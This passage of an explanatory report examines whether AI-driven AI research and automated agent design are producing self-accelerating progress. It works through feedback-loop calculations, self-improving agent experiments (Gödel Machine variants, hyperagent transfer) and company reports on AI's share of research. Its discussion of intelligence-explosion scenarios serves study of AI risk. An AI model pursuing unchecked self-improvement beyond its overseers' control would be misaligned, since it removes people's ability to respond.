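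They expect the largest boosts where checking results takes few resources, such as in elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model. Harness design is mostly elicitation. They expect smaller boosts in the design of neural networks, where checking an idea takes more. Agents may therefore become very good at improving harnesses well before they can improve the models inside them, which is how a spurt would begin. The spurt could also be confined to "narrow" capabilities, with agents improving quickly at optimising code that has a clear score but more slowly at work that is harder to grade.

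### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these considerations into one condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort per unit of capability} \times \text{capability per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their product plays the same role as f in the simple loop.

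For the first factor, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On past trends, doubling a model's effective training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. A better algorithm should have the same effect if it simply acts like more compute.

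Nobody has measured the second factor properly, so they work out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to double for every doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so those points must double research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

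They then estimate the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They therefore conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but add that the loops seem to be getting stronger.

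In the simple loop, 9% per point gives an f of about 0.56, which would multiply other gains by about 2.3 and could make steady progress considerably faster. The true figure may well be lower. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, according to the source that reports it, and research also depends on experiments, which don't speed up just because engineers work faster.

Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent models may have contributed more than earlier ones. If productivity had risen from twice to four times the original level over the last four points, the current effect would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper lists a newer estimate from Epoch AI, in which efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold each year instead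 of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, below the 9% average. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

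The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more chips and data. This loop is slower, but it could relieve some of the bottlenecks and help sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. Power shortages, limits on investment and local opposition to data centres could weaken this loop. In their note, the two METR authors call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

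Experts take the possibility seriously but disagree about its likelihood. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. But saying that this could happen is a weak claim. In August 2025, METR asked whether growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, would become three times faster by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%.

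These estimates cover all the ways in which AI speeds up AI research, of which automated agent design is only one. A modest improvement in how AI systems design agents could make a large difference if the other feedback loops were already close to sustaining themselves. Suppose automated design supplies a fifth of the total feedback. If f is 0.56 with automated design, it would be 0.45 without, and the multiplier would fall from 2.3 to 1.8. If f is 0.95 with automated design, removing the same fifth would cut the multiplier from 20 to about 4.

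## Has any self-improving system been shown to speed up?

No published experiment shows a system that keeps getting faster at improving itself. The closest result comes from *Hyperagents*, in which meta agents that had evolved on two tasks were much better than the original meta agent at designing agents for a third task. AI companies report that AI does a growing share of their research, but that share doesn't show whether progress is speeding up.

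### What would count as evidence

Evidence of a speed-up could come from a long run in which later rounds gain more per unit of computation than earlier ones. It could also come from a test in which an improved designer and the original start from the same agent with the same budget, and the improved one produces a better agent. Such a test measures the designer directly, but one success shows only that the designer improved once.

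A rising score isn't enough, because a designer that never changes can also raise a score. Even a score that rises faster and faster can mislead, as a simple model in *Mendel Gödel Machine* helps to show. An agent has L parts, of which d are defective, and each task requires k randomly chosen parts to work at once. The chance of solving a task is

$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

Suppose the agent has 20 parts, 10 of them defective, and each task requires five. If the designer repairs two parts per round, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33%, 59% and finally 100%. The gain per round grows from 5 points to 41, although the designer repairs parts at the same rate. Real coding tasks also require several things to go right, such as finding the bug, editing the right code and checking the result.

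Whether a search appears to speed up also depends on whether progress is measured per agent or per test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests run and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, 1,000 tests allow about 63 agents, but 2,000 allow only about 96. The first 63 agents require about 16 tests each, and the next 33 require about 30 each. If every new agent brought the same gain, progress would be steady per agent but would slow down per test.

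### The published curves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, so a burst or stall in its progress could be due to chance. Their comparison of self-editing with a version in which the starting agent made every edit is more useful. At the costs they report, the search gained about 1.4 points per $1,000 with self-editing and about 1.9 without it. This doesn't show a speed-up per dollar, but it doesn't show that self-editing slowed the search either, because later points are usually harder to gain.

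The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent matched a leading human-designed one, but a final score doesn't measure the pace of improvement. The system estimates an agent's potential as a parent from the pooled success rate of its clade (the agent and its descendants), which doesn't measure pace either. An agent that solves half of the tasks and produces only copies of itself has a clade success rate of 50% without any improvement.

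*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports faster improvement than both earlier systems. Its agents compare several attempts before editing, which in the paper's model makes each edit more likely to repair a real defect. But in that model the agents don't get better at making repairs as they improve, so the speed-up comes from a better method that people designed.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each version of their hyperagents five times, so their curves depend less on a single lucky run. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and scoring never changed. They measured improvement by iteration rather than by computation, and later agents could make more model calls in each iteration. They state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

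### Moving a designer to a new task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the designers directly. They had hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design create agents to grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. Each agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades. The training, validation and test sets each contained 100 solutions.

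They measured each meta agent's skill with a metric called improvement@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and generates up to k new task agents:

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A'} \,\mathrm{score}(A') - \mathrm{score}(A)$$

Here A′ ranges over the new agents, and k was 50. The researchers chose the best agent by its validation score and then measured its gain on the test set, so a lucky validation score wouldn't inflate the result. The meta agent couldn't edit itself during the test, so the metric reflects only what it had learned beforehand.

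They also had to choose which hyperagent to transfer from each of the five earlier runs. They wanted good parents rather than high scorers, so they gave each agent i a growth score:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (s_j - s_i)\, 0.6^{\,\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

D(i) is the set of agent i's descendants, s is an agent's score, and dist is the number of generations between agent i and a descendant. Gains in later generations count for less because agent i contributed less to them. For example, suppose one agent scores 50% and its two children score 25% and 20%, while another scores 40% and its children score 55% and 60%. Their growth scores are −0.165 and 0.105, so the second is the better parent. An agent that only copies itself has a growth score of zero. In the experiment, an agent needed at least three descendants to qualify.

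The researchers then transferred the whole hyperagent, only its meta agent, only its task agent, or neither, and ran each version five times.

| Part transferred | Gain in each of the five runs | Median gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 (0.000–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 (0.000–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
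| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Five runs per version is a small sample, but every run with the full transfer beat every run without any transfer. If transfer made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252.

As another control, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues transferred agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents' median gain was 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.010. The researchers attribute this to that system's dependence on instructions people wrote for each domain.

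The hyperagents did learn something about designing agents that carried over to a new task, but it is harder to say how much. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and picking one of the four grades at random would be right about a quarter of the time. ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader made up of one detailed prompt and some code to read the reply, scored 0.670 on the same test. Much of the 0.63 gain may therefore come from getting a capable model's answers into a valid format. The original meta agent usually failed to do this in 50 attempts, but it was a weak baseline because it had only a one-line instruction.

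A fairer comparison would start both designers from an agent that already works. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did part of this by having a transferred meta agent improve ProofAutoGrader. After 200 iterations, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, a gain of three solutions out of 100. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but that benchmark includes the solutions that guided the search. They don't report giving the same grader to the original meta agent, so we can't tell from this result whether the transferred one was the better designer.

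### Does the advantage grow?

In a further experiment, the hyperagents could keep editing themselves while they worked on maths grading. After 200 iterations, those that started from transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for those that started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant.

The hyperagents that started from scratch almost caught up with the transferred designers, whereas we would expect the better designers to pull further ahead if self-improvement were compounding. The transferred designers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations without any self-editing, so four times as many iterations with self-editing added only one point. These were separate runs with wide intervals, but there was still room to improve, since ProofAutoGrader scored higher.

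Transfer can still save computation if the transferred designer is used on more than one new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations of self-editing use about 33 million tokens and that testing one grading agent uses 0.11 million. At those rates, 50 iterations on maths grading use about 22 million tokens and 200 iterations use 88 million. The earlier run that produced a transferred designer used about 84 million. Adding 50 iterations on one new task brings the total to 106 million, more than 200 iterations from scratch would use. For two new tasks, the total would be 128 million, against 176 million from scratch. This comparison is rough, because a fresh run might reach a similar score well before iteration 200.

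In the experiment that let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, the initial rule chose at random. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of upper confidence bound selection, a well-known method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents the search has rarely tried. The average score on paper review and robot reward design was 0.491 with the agents' own rules, between 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with a human-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant.

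### Reports from AI companies

In 2025, AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Halving that time would take 69 successive savings of the same size. To show acceleration, Google would also need evidence that models trained with these savings help AlphaEvolve find further savings sooner.

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, so the most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. Their figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, not just agent design.

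In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at that level or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

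IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Claude may overrate its own contribution, and it could miss work that people did without leaving a written record.

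The rise from under 1% to 26% is steep, but its size depends on where the line between two levels falls. If many tasks were just below "leads" in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them across that line.

The figure also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the next 64% of the work, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. Both calculations assume that each task's share of the total reflects the time it takes, and that research never waits for computing power or human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

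Data on the models themselves could show a speedup more directly. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimates of its models' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. If it changed at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier rate. The second estimate relies heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6. Neither estimate shows how much of the change came from AI doing research, since more training compute could have the same effect. In its system card for the later Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

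OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. But this figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a failed idea count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

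The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. Its agents' success rate rose between January and July. Over the last six months, though, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

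High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as its measures of agent use.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary quotes Anthropic's statement that AI systems are becoming "exponentially more powerful" and have begun to automate more of their own development. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the first claim doesn't imply acceleration, and the second is about AI's share of the work rather than the speed of progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless called for regulation and a broader slowdown. That position doesn't depend on proof that acceleration has begun. Proof would require several rounds of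 progress, each faster than the last, and each round would leave less time to respond.
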